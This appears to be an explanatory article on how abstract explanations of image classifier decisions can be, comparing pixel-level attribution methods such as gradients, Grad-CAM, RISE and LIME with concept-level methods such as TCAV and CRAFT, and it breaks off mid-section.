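# Choosing the level of abstraction for explanations of image classifier decisions

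## What does the level of abstraction of an explanation mean?

An image classifier takes in an image and scores each label in a fixed set, such as "banana", "dragonfly" and "shovel". Its decision is the label with the highest score. An explanation of that decision is an account of why that label scored highest. It can be given in terms of the colour values of single pixels, a region of the image, or a named property such as "striped" or "yellow". The level of abstraction of an explanation is how general its terms are. Anyone who builds, audits or relies on a classifier has to choose a level, even if only by choosing software that produces explanations at only one level.

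### From pixel values to a label

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. Each pixel contributes three, for the strength of red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier outputs a much shorter list, with one probability for each class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write the classifier as a function $f$ from $d$ input numbers to $C$ probabilities, where $f_c(x)$ is the probability it assigns to class $c$ for image $x$. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, $C$ is usually 1,000. The probabilities add up to one even when the image shows none of these classes.

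The layers lie between the list of pixel values and the list of label scores. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design, a layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually with negative values set to zero. Each subsequent layer takes the previous layer's output as its input and can combine those results, so early layers come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and combine information across all of them, but they also turn pixel values into label scores through layers of internal features.

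An image classifier learns its internal features during training, without anyone specifying them. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples to raise the probability of the right label, and it can produce any features that help. Some of these features match things people have words for, while others do not. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes how Bau and colleagues measured the extent to which single units inside a network act as "detectors" for one particular kind of thing in the image. An explanation of why the classifier chose "banana" therefore has to translate the network's features into terms a person understands, and it can follow those features more or less closely.

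### One photograph, five explanations

Explanation A is more abstract than explanation B if B's terms imply A's but not the reverse. For example, everything scarlet is red, but some red things are not scarlet, so an explanation that cites red is more abstract than one that cites scarlet. The property cited in the more abstract explanation applies to every image that the other property applies to, and to others too.

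A photograph of a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel is useful for comparing explanations. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, found that an ImageNet classifier labelled it "banana" with high confidence. They were looking for such failures, so for the dragonfly class they downloaded 81,413 photographs, removed those that a pair of ResNet-50 networks (a common convolutional design) classified correctly, and picked 80 by hand from the remaining 8,925. The example still works for this purpose, although the failures are old. A ResNet-50 got 2.17% of their collection right, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, reached 53.95%.

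The most literal explanation of why a classifier labels an image "banana" lists the colour value of each of the image's 50,176 pixels. This explanation is true, but it applies to only one image. A reader can use it to predict that an identical copy will get the same label. If the photographer had moved the camera slightly, the list would no longer apply.

At the next level up, the explanation identifies a region of the image. A pixel-level attribution gives each pixel or small region a number for its influence on the output, and a saliency map shows these numbers as a heatmap over the image. Many methods compute the numbers using the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Suppose the map highlights the blade of the shovel. A generous reading is that these pixels, coloured as they are, produced the label whatever surrounds them. The reader can then predict that the label should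 remain "banana" if the edges of the picture are repainted, but may well change if the blade is covered. The reader still cannot tell what would happen if the blade were blue, or if it lay in the opposite corner of a different photograph.

The explanation "because there is a yellow shovel" uses concepts rather than pixel positions. A concept is a visual property, part, object or situation that a person can recognise across many images. A concept-level explanation identifies the concepts that influenced the output, either by naming them or by showing concept images, which are example pictures or patches that show what the classifier responded to. From "yellow shovel" the reader can predict that other photographs with yellow shovels, at any angle or position, will tend to be classified as "banana", and that a red shovel will not have this effect.

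"Because the picture is mostly yellow" is still more abstract, but only if the shovel fills most of the frame, so that a picture of a yellow shovel is also mostly yellow. This explanation also covers close-ups of yellow raincoats and fields of rapeseed. For a small yellow shovel on a large lawn, "yellow shovel" predicts "banana" but "mostly yellow" does not.

The most abstract explanation for the label "banana" is "because there is an object of some colour". Nearly every photograph fits this description, so if the explanation is read as a rule, it wrongly predicts "banana" for nearly all of them. If it is read as a weaker claim, it predicts nothing. As explanations become more abstract, they apply to more images, until they no longer separate the images that get the label from those that don't. Philosophers have tried to state exactly how abstract an explanation should be.

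Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the colour in the photograph, and the classifier labelled the altered versions correctly. This rules out the shovel's shape as a sufficient cause of the error, along with "an object of some colour", which fits the altered versions equally well. The result also counts against a rival explanation. Li and colleagues hypothesised that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds make many of these photographs hard to classify, and they raised accuracy by using object detection to reduce the influence of the background. They may be right about the collection as a whole, but changing the shovel's colour does not change how much of the frame it fills. Recolouring cannot distinguish between "yellow shovel" and "mostly yellow", because it removes both at once. Separating them would require a photograph of a large yellow thing that is not a shovel. Hendrycks and colleagues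 conclude only that models "may rely too heavily on color and texture".

Tests of this kind can give mixed results. For *The Confusion is Real* (2026), researchers used an image editor to turn the leaves of three maples from autumn colours to green. A ResNet-50 changed its classification of two of them from "maple tree" to "oak tree", as an explanation by leaf colour predicts, but classified the third as a willow. Recolouring a green maple that the network had already classified correctly raised the probability of "maple tree" only from 14.62% to 15.67%, and the results for oaks were less clear. With only five maples tested, this is modest support for "leaf colour" as an explanation. A list of pixel values could not be supported in this way, because it makes no prediction about a recoloured tree.

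### What abstraction is not

Writers often use the same words for level of abstraction and for several related distinctions, one of which is scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over many images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods this way. Scope does not determine the level of abstraction. "Mostly yellow" can explain one label or describe a general tendency of the classifier, and a global explanation can stay very close to the pixels. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built training images in which a coloured square in the upper-left corner tended to go with a particular class. If a classifier has learned this association, the colour of that corner explains many of its decisions, although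 it is hardly an abstract feature.

Explanations also differ in whether they identify the place in the image that affected the output or the property of that place that did so. A saliency map over the shovel marks a place but leaves the reader to guess whether the colour, the outline or the sheen of the metal affected the output. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of highlighted patches in general, and to address it they paid crowd workers to describe what the highlighted areas contained. An auditor could then ask whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the red cross and the flash light or by the blue sky behind them. Both place and property can be given at any level of abstraction. For example, "somewhere in the background" is an abstract answer about place, and an exact shade of yellow is a very specific answer about property. Sometimes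 place has no useful answer, as in another of the datasets that Dembinsky and colleagues built, where a colour cast over the entire image goes with the class.

Balayn and colleagues also call some concepts coarser than others, such as an ambulance's overall shape compared with its flash light. These concepts differ as whole and part, and neither implies the other, so the definition by implication does not rank them. The definition leaves many pairs of explanations unranked, which is a limitation.

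The level of abstraction of an explanation is different from the specificity of the label being explained, which Elisha and colleagues call granularity. "Why Husky?" and "Why Dog?" are questions of different granularity, but each can be answered at different levels of abstraction. For example, one can answer "Why Husky?" with a heatmap or with "blue eyes". A related term in psychology is the basic level, the middle level of a category hierarchy at which people usually name things, such as "dog" between "animal" and "Dalmatian". Granularity still affects which explanations are useful. Elisha and colleagues point out that a map highlighting fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the label was "dog" and not "cat".

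Their example depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind, a point with a long history outside computing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology which holds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. In Miller's example, six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", although not every six-legged animal is a beetle. For the shovel, "mostly yellow" is a decent answer to "why banana rather than dragonfly?" but doesn't explain why the label was "banana" rather than "lemon".

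An explanation's length is different from its level of abstraction, though the two are easy to confuse because a list of pixels is long and "mostly yellow" is short. "The pixel in row 80, column 112 is yellow" is short and about as concrete as an explanation gets. "There is a yellow shovel, or a yellow raincoat, or a yellow bus" is longer than "there is a yellow shovel" and, by the definition, more abstract. Both length and level also differ from what Bodria and colleagues call complexity, the effort a user needs to comprehend an explanation, which depends partly on the user's background. For example, a botanist may understand a long technical description of a leaf faster than a layman understands a short one.

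### Justification, plausibility and faithfulness

All this assumes that the explanation is about the classifier, but people asked to account for a label often justify it instead. A justification, as Miller uses the word, gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. "It has a slender body and two pairs of long wings" justifies the label "dragonfly" whether or not the classifier used the wings. The label "banana" on the shovel picture has an explanation but no good justification, because it is wrong.

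An explanation can therefore be judged by two standards. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the classifier computed. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation that cites wings is more plausible than one that cites yellowness, but the recolouring test suggests that the yellowness explanation is more faithful.

An experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that a saliency map can shift to the right place without a matching shift in what the classifier relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, added misleading cues such as a coloured square, and trained classifiers with several methods. Methods that pushed the saliency map towards the garment improved its agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, by the researchers' measure. However, they raised accuracy on images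 where the cue no longer predicted the class by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training pictures, above all by showing the garment alone, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the classifiers rely more on the garment. The images were small and synthetic, so the results don't show how often the same thing happens with commercial systems.

Written explanations raise the same difficulty. *CAuSE* (2025) measures plausibility by how closely a generated explanation resembles a human-written one, and faithfulness by whether the explanation method and the classifier make the same predictions. It describes a trade-off between the two because the classifier may not reason as people do, though the trade-off presumably disappears when it does.

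Explanations can also be judged by their diagnosticity, which is how well someone could infer the label from the explanation without seeing the image. "A long, curved yellow fruit" is highly diagnostic of "banana", but it is false of the shovel picture. There is much better evidence for "mostly yellow", although it is less diagnostic.

Faithfulness alone does not determine the right level of abstraction, however. The full list of pixel values is entirely faithful but useless to almost everyone. Ross cites the psychologist Frank Keil's 2006 remark that explanations "suffer if presented at the wrong level of detail". In Keil's example, John boards a train from New Haven to New York. A good explanation is that he had tickets for a Broadway show. Another is that he moved his right foot from the platform to the train and followed with his left, which is accurate but too low-level. A third is that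 he believed the train would take him to New York. This is also accurate, but too high-level because it applies to practically every passenger, much as "an object of some colour" fits practically every photograph.

Keil argues from the example without measuring anything, and his levels don't strictly fit the definition above, because having a theatre ticket neither implies nor follows from moving the right foot. Still, all three answers are true, but only one would help a friend who wonders where John has gone, while a railway inspector investigating a fall on the platform would want the one about his foot.

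## What does a pixel-level attribution tell us, and what does it leave out?

Common pixel-level attribution methods measure different kinds of influence. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM adds up the features detected by a late layer of the network. RISE blacks out random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

### Three ways of computing the numbers

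Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a classifier so simple that it needs no special method. Suppose the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image:

$$S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The size of each weight then shows how much the corresponding number matters. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $x_0$ it behaves roughly like one, with weights

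$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient $w$. Each pixel has three entries in $w$, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value. A pixel with gradients of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue gets the value 0.05. The map doesn't show that green mattered most, or that less green would have raised the score.

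A high value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot, which is different from the pixel having contributed a lot to the score. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show the difference with an artificial classifier for two-pixel images. Its score peaks when both pixels have the value 127 and drops sharply on every side. Both pixels are crucial, but at the top of the peak the gradient is zero. A popular remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a blank "baseline" image $x'$, usually black, and adds up the gradients on the way from there to the real image. Number $i$ in the image receives

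$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the input image and the black baseline. But a black pixel always gets zero because it matches the baseline. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' photograph of a black beetle, the bright background gets credit but the centre of the beetle gets none, so they use a white baseline as well as a black one.

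Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on a late convolutional layer. The output of such a layer is a stack of small grids, called channels. Each channel $A^k$ records how strongly one learned feature responded at each position. Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the channel's $Z$ positions:

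$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then takes the weighted sum of the channels and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where they respond with 4 and 1 gets a total of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A position where they respond with 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the map shows as 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because those positions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they found that the maps located objects less accurately when they kept the negative totals.

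The resulting map is coarse. In one network, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the usual 224 by 224 pixel image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reports that maps on such a grid pick out the right part of a signing hand but can't resolve the edges of individual fingers.

RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by a random mask $M$ that keeps some pixels and darkens others, record the classifier's output, and repeat this with $N$ masks. The value for pixel $\lambda$ is

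$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image that a mask keeps. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a plainer reading, on which the value is the average prediction over the masks that keep the pixel. Masking every pixel independently would allow $2^{50,176}$ different masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a classifier's output for no visible reason. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 8,000 masks per image for a ResNet-50, which makes RISE far slower than one backward pass. Its independence from the network's design does make it a useful control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it this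 way, on the reasoning that a method with access to the network's internals gains nothing from them if it does no better than RISE.

### Four regions, worked through

An even simpler method is to cover one part of the image at a time, as Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Suppose a classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a goldfinch, and we divide the photograph into four regions. A region's attribution is how much that probability falls when a grey patch covers the region.

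| Region covered | Probability of "goldfinch" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Head | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wing | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Branch | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Sky | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The last column is the map. A heatmap would show the wing in the hottest colour, the head in a milder one and the sky in none. The branch has a negative value because the classifier is slightly more confident without it. The values add up to 0.75 instead of 0.90. The method doesn't guarantee that they match, because the effect of covering one region can depend on which others are visible.

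### Superpixels

Explaining a decision by regions of the image requires choosing where those regions begin and end. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that a standard segmentation program finds without using the classifier. LIME makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight per superpixel, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation consists of the superpixels with the largest weights, for example the top ten. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), as the number of copies grows, the weights converge to values that depend only on the classifier and the image.

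Superpixels are a first step up in abstraction from pixels. If a pixel mattered, then something in its superpixel mattered, but something in a superpixel can matter without that particular pixel mattering. The step is small because a superpixel still belongs to a single photograph.

There is some evidence that grouping pixels makes an attribution more reliable as well as easier to read. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found positive and negative values for "cat" scattered among the single pixels, but the values added up to a positive total over the cat and a negative total over the dog. Their method, XRAI, segments the image at six scales and ranks the segments by their integrated gradients per unit of area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes XRAI as only a layer on top of integrated gradients, which improves readability without changing the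 underlying attribution. Although the pixel values stay the same, their sum can still be more trustworthy than the individual values if their errors cancel out. The weakness of grouping is that it depends on the segmentation. If a superpixel crosses the boundary between a bird and a branch, its single weight can't separate the two, and Petsiuk and colleagues blame superpixels for LIME's worse maps in their comparison.

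### Where, but not what

Like the saliency map over the shovel, the goldfinch table doesn't show which property of the region the classifier used. A classifier that relied on the wing's colour, one that relied on its texture and one that relied on its outline could all produce this table, because a grey patch removes all three properties at once. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) describe this as a gap between where a model "looks" and what it "sees".

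Viewers can easily overlook this gap because they fill it in themselves. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. The guess is sensible, but it goes beyond the map, which would look the same if the animal's posture had misled the network. Recolouring the sheep would help to show whether colour was the cause, as recolouring did for the shovel.

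Grad-CAM computes some information about the "what", in the form of a separate weight for each learned feature, but loses it in the final sum, which leaves only one total per position. Keeping the features separate would not help most readers, because learned features have no names. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed the problem in a picture that their network labelled "tiger cat". The map highlighted the cat but did not show why the label was "tiger cat" rather than some other kind of cat. They then multiplied the map by a finer one from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each step back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes. But the stripes are also in the photograph, so a method could highlight them even if the classifier had not used them.

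Superpixels also fail when the classifier relies on a property that has no specific location in the image, like the colour cast in Dembinsky and colleagues' dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that switching superpixels on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### Several regions can each be enough

A single map also doesn't show how regions combine. Suppose a second goldfinch classifier outputs 0.90 when the head or the wing is visible, and 0.10 when neither is. Covering one region at a time gives every region an attribution of zero, even though covering the head and wing together lowers the output to 0.10.

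RISE does better here because its masks hide several regions at once. If each mask keeps each region with probability one half, the average output is 0.90 over the masks that keep the head, 0.90 for the wing, and 0.70 for the branch and the sky. A third classifier gives 0.90 only if the head and the wing are both visible, and 0.10 otherwise. Its RISE values are 0.50 for the head and the wing and 0.30 for the branch and the sky. For both classifiers, the head and wing score 0.20 higher than the other regions. Once software stretches each map to fill the colour scale, the two heatmaps are identical, even though hiding only the head leaves the earlier classifier's output at 0.90 and lowers the third's to 0.10.

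In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often real classifications have this structure. They divided each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into 49 square patches and searched for small sets of patches that, shown alone, kept the VGG network's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. A set counted only if no smaller set inside it also met that threshold. For 80% of the images, they found such a set with ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. When they added patches in the order given by Grad-CAM, ten patches were enough to reach the 90% threshold for only about half of the images.

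Their figures for the number of separate sets per image are less clear. They report an average of about two when the sets share no patches, and about five when two sets may share one patch. However, their breakdown shows 79% of images with only one set in the stricter case, which does not fit an average near two. In that breakdown, about 18% of images have two or more sufficient sets with no patches in common, and about 31% have two to five if sets may share one patch. Even on these lower figures, one heatmap gives an incomplete account of a substantial minority of decisions. The search was also not exhaustive, so it may have missed some sets.

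Shitole and colleagues propose replacing the single map with a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient sets of patches, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each level below shows the versions with one more patch removed, along with the classifier's confidence for each, until the confidence falls below 40%. A reader can see both that the head alone is enough and which part of it the classifier needs. The graph takes longer to read than a heatmap and, like a heatmap, shows only which parts of the image matter.

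### Do the maps reflect the classifier?

The discussion so far has assumed that a map at least correctly locates the pixels that mattered to the decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with two kinds of randomisation. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the map at each stage. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes under such randomisation, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

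The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier, produced strikingly similar pictures. The cat's stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM map are therefore poor evidence that the classifier used stripes. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird was still visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the image.

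Grobrügge and colleagues cite this study as finding that saliency maps are independent of the model and its training, which overstates the result, since only some methods failed the weight test. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Researchers still use the test for this limited purpose, and the maps pass it in both *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a plant disease classifier.

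A more demanding test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the label's probability as they disappear. A small area under the curve means that the map ranked the important pixels first. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, so a large area is better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM, against 0.211 for removing pixels in random order, which suggests that the map finds pixels that affect the output, at least on that classifier.

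There is no neutral way to remove a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the pixels added to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the removal method matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they painted patches black, removing them in random order scored 0.355 (lower is better) and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps appeared almost worthless. When they made the transformer ignore the patches instead, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods, one of them Grad-CAM, scored 0.336. The test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right on only 57% of them, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other cases. But the maps were the same in both tests, so the change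 in their apparent quality came from how the patches were removed.

Researchers also disagree about which measures to use. *AgroVisNet* prefers Grad-CAM to a later variant, Grad-CAM++, partly because its average drop in confidence is smaller (41.5% against 61.6%). *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) omits this measure because of a flaw that other researchers identified in 2024. The paper also explains why comparing a map with the object's outline can't show whether the map is faithful, because annotators can't mark in advance which evidence a classifier relies on. If a classifier relies on the branch a bird is sitting on, a faithful map will miss the bird.

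Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found the opposite failure in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, one of the largest recent comparisons, which tested 15 methods on three sets of images. Guided Grad-CAM was the best at placing its brightest pixel on the object, succeeding 91% of the time. Yet its values had almost no correlation with the changes in output when pixels were removed, and its maps for the correct class and for a random other class were nearly the same. Kavak and Wachinger's own version of integrated gradients, which averages over 16 random-noise baselines, did best overall, coming first on seven of nine measures. Its values still had a correlation of only 0.21 with the changes in output, compared with 0.02 for the standard version with a black baseline. Some of this weakness may come from the test, which filled the removed pixels with an average colour. Still, current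 maps seem better at ranking parts of an image than at predicting how much each part matters.

### What only the pixel level can show

A pixel-level attribution doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand what the classifier might be using. Suppose most of the horse photographs in a training set came from one agency, which prints its watermark in the lower left corner. An auditor listing concepts for horses would think of manes and saddles, not watermarks, even though watermarks are easy to name. If the classifier relied on the watermark, a faithful map would highlight that corner whether or not anyone had thought of it.

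Border artefacts are harder to put into words. Resizing or scanning can leave a thin rim or a sharp corner that people ignore but a network may respond to. Shitole and colleagues saw signs of this in their own method. The network needed more visible patches to reach the same confidence when they blacked out the rest of the image than when they blurred it, and they suspect that the artificial edges around the black areas were the cause.

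For some small perturbations there is no everyday concept at all. Near a given image the score behaves like a weighted sum, so changing every number in the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, raises the score by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose colours run from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.005. The label's score then rises by about 7.5 over 150,528 numbers. If the other classes' scores stay the same, that multiplies the odds of the label by about 1,800, though no colour value changes by more than a hundredth of its range and the picture looks the same. "There is a yellow shovel" is as true of the altered photograph as of the original, so it cannot explain why the two get different labels. The signed gradient at full resolution can explain this, but a Grad-CAM cell or a superpixel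 is too coarse to show the pattern, and the map of Simonyan and colleagues leaves out the signs.

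## What does a concept-level explanation add, and what can go wrong with it?

A concept-level explanation is meant to show whether the classifier used the colour, texture or outline of the goldfinch's wing, which a heatmap over the wing does not show. It can come from testing a concept the user supplies, searching the network for concepts, building a classifier that has to predict concepts before it predicts a label, or generating a sentence.

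### Testing a concept that the user supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to answer questions such as whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label. The user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the activations at one layer, which are the list of numbers $a(x)$ that the layer outputs for image $x$. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

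Moving a zebra photograph's activations a little way along $v$ makes them more like those of striped things. The directional derivative measures what this does to the score for class $c$:

$$D(x) = \nabla_a S_c(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two features and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For a photograph with the gradient $(0.4, -0.1)$, $D$ is $0.24 - 0.08 = 0.16$, so making it slightly more "striped" would raise its zebra score. For one with the gradient $(0.1, -0.3)$, $D$ is $0.06 - 0.24 = -0.18$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $D$ is positive. If $D$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

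The score is the share of photographs for which $D$ is positive, regardless of its size, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1.0, higher than the 0.5 for a concept with a large positive effect on only half of them.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

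Among the concepts that passed, "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons. A heatmap of one apron photograph could highlight the wearer, but a reader would need many such maps, and some guesswork, to infer "female" from them.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The saliency maps therefore failed to convey the answer, but the experiment didn't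 test whether people would have read it correctly from TCAV scores, because the workers never saw them.

TCAV is of little use when nobody thinks to test the right concept. Someone who tests only manes and saddles will not discover the watermark on the horse photographs. However, TCAV can sometimes show that something is missing. Kim and colleagues altered a picture imperceptibly until a network labelled it "zebra" with 99% confidence, and the picture's TCAV scores for the usual concepts differed from those of real zebras. The difference suggests that the decision was unusual but does not explain what caused it.

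### Finding concepts in patches of images

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, let the network's activations supply the list of concepts. Their method starts with the images that the classifier labels, say, "chain saw". It includes the mistakes, because the aim is to learn what the classifier does and not what the annotators meant. CRAFT cuts patches out of these images, enlarges them to the usual input size and records the activations at one layer, averaged over each patch. The result is a table $A$ with one row per patch and one column per learned feature. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to $A$:

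$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, which is a mixture of features. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. For example, with three features and the two concepts $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$, a patch containing 1.5 of the first and 0.5 of the second has the activations $(3, 1.5, 2)$. CRAFT starts from the activations and finds the concepts and amounts. Because $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to give patterns that people recognise.

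The user sees each concept as a set of the image patches that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpreted the sets as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. An auditor listing concepts for chain saws would probably have left out jeans.

If the patches for a concept look like a jumble, CRAFT can take the 10% of patches where the concept is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into narrower ones, which give the user a less abstract explanation. In a small experiment, people without a background in computer vision found the narrower concepts somewhat more coherent.

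CRAFT also replaces TCAV's directional derivative, because Fel and colleagues argue that gradients are noisy, and more so at layers far from the output. It multiplies the amounts of the concepts by random numbers $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ between 0 and 1 and watches the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if all the other multipliers were fixed:

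$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for every multiplier except $M_i$. If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that each concept counts only when the other is present, both indices are 4/7, or about 0.57. When the indices add up to more than 1, the concepts interact, which a heatmap can't show. The indices don't show how the concepts interact, because both are also 4/7 when either concept is enough without the other, as in $Y = M_1 + M_2 - M_1 M_2$. They therefore can't distinguish the goldfinch classifier that needs both the head and the wing from the one that needs only one of them.

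In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices changed the classifier's output faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol ranking, but it can't show that people will name the concepts correctly.

### Showing the concept and its place together

TCAV's score summarises a whole class, so it doesn't show where a concept appears in an image. CRAFT does, because it can compute how the amount of a concept in an image depends on each pixel. Any pixel-level method can then draw one heatmap per concept instead of one per label. Fel and colleagues show a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT marks two areas and attaches concept images to each, which look like dirt and like the ski pants that people wear to clear snow from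 a drive. The reader learns where each concept is and what it looks like, and can check one against the other.

CRAFT's square patches may contain parts of several objects, so Grobrügge and colleagues' method, HU-MCD, cuts images along the outlines found by Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. It also carries each outline through the network's layers and discards activations that come only from outside it, which reduces the artificial edges created by filling the surrounding area with grey or black. HU-MCD then groups segments with similar activations and describes each group by several directions in the layer, whereas TCAV uses only one.

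The last step of many networks is a weighted sum, so HU-MCD can split the score for a label exactly:

$$S_c = b + \sum_k w \cdot \phi_k + w \cdot \phi_{\text{rest}}$$

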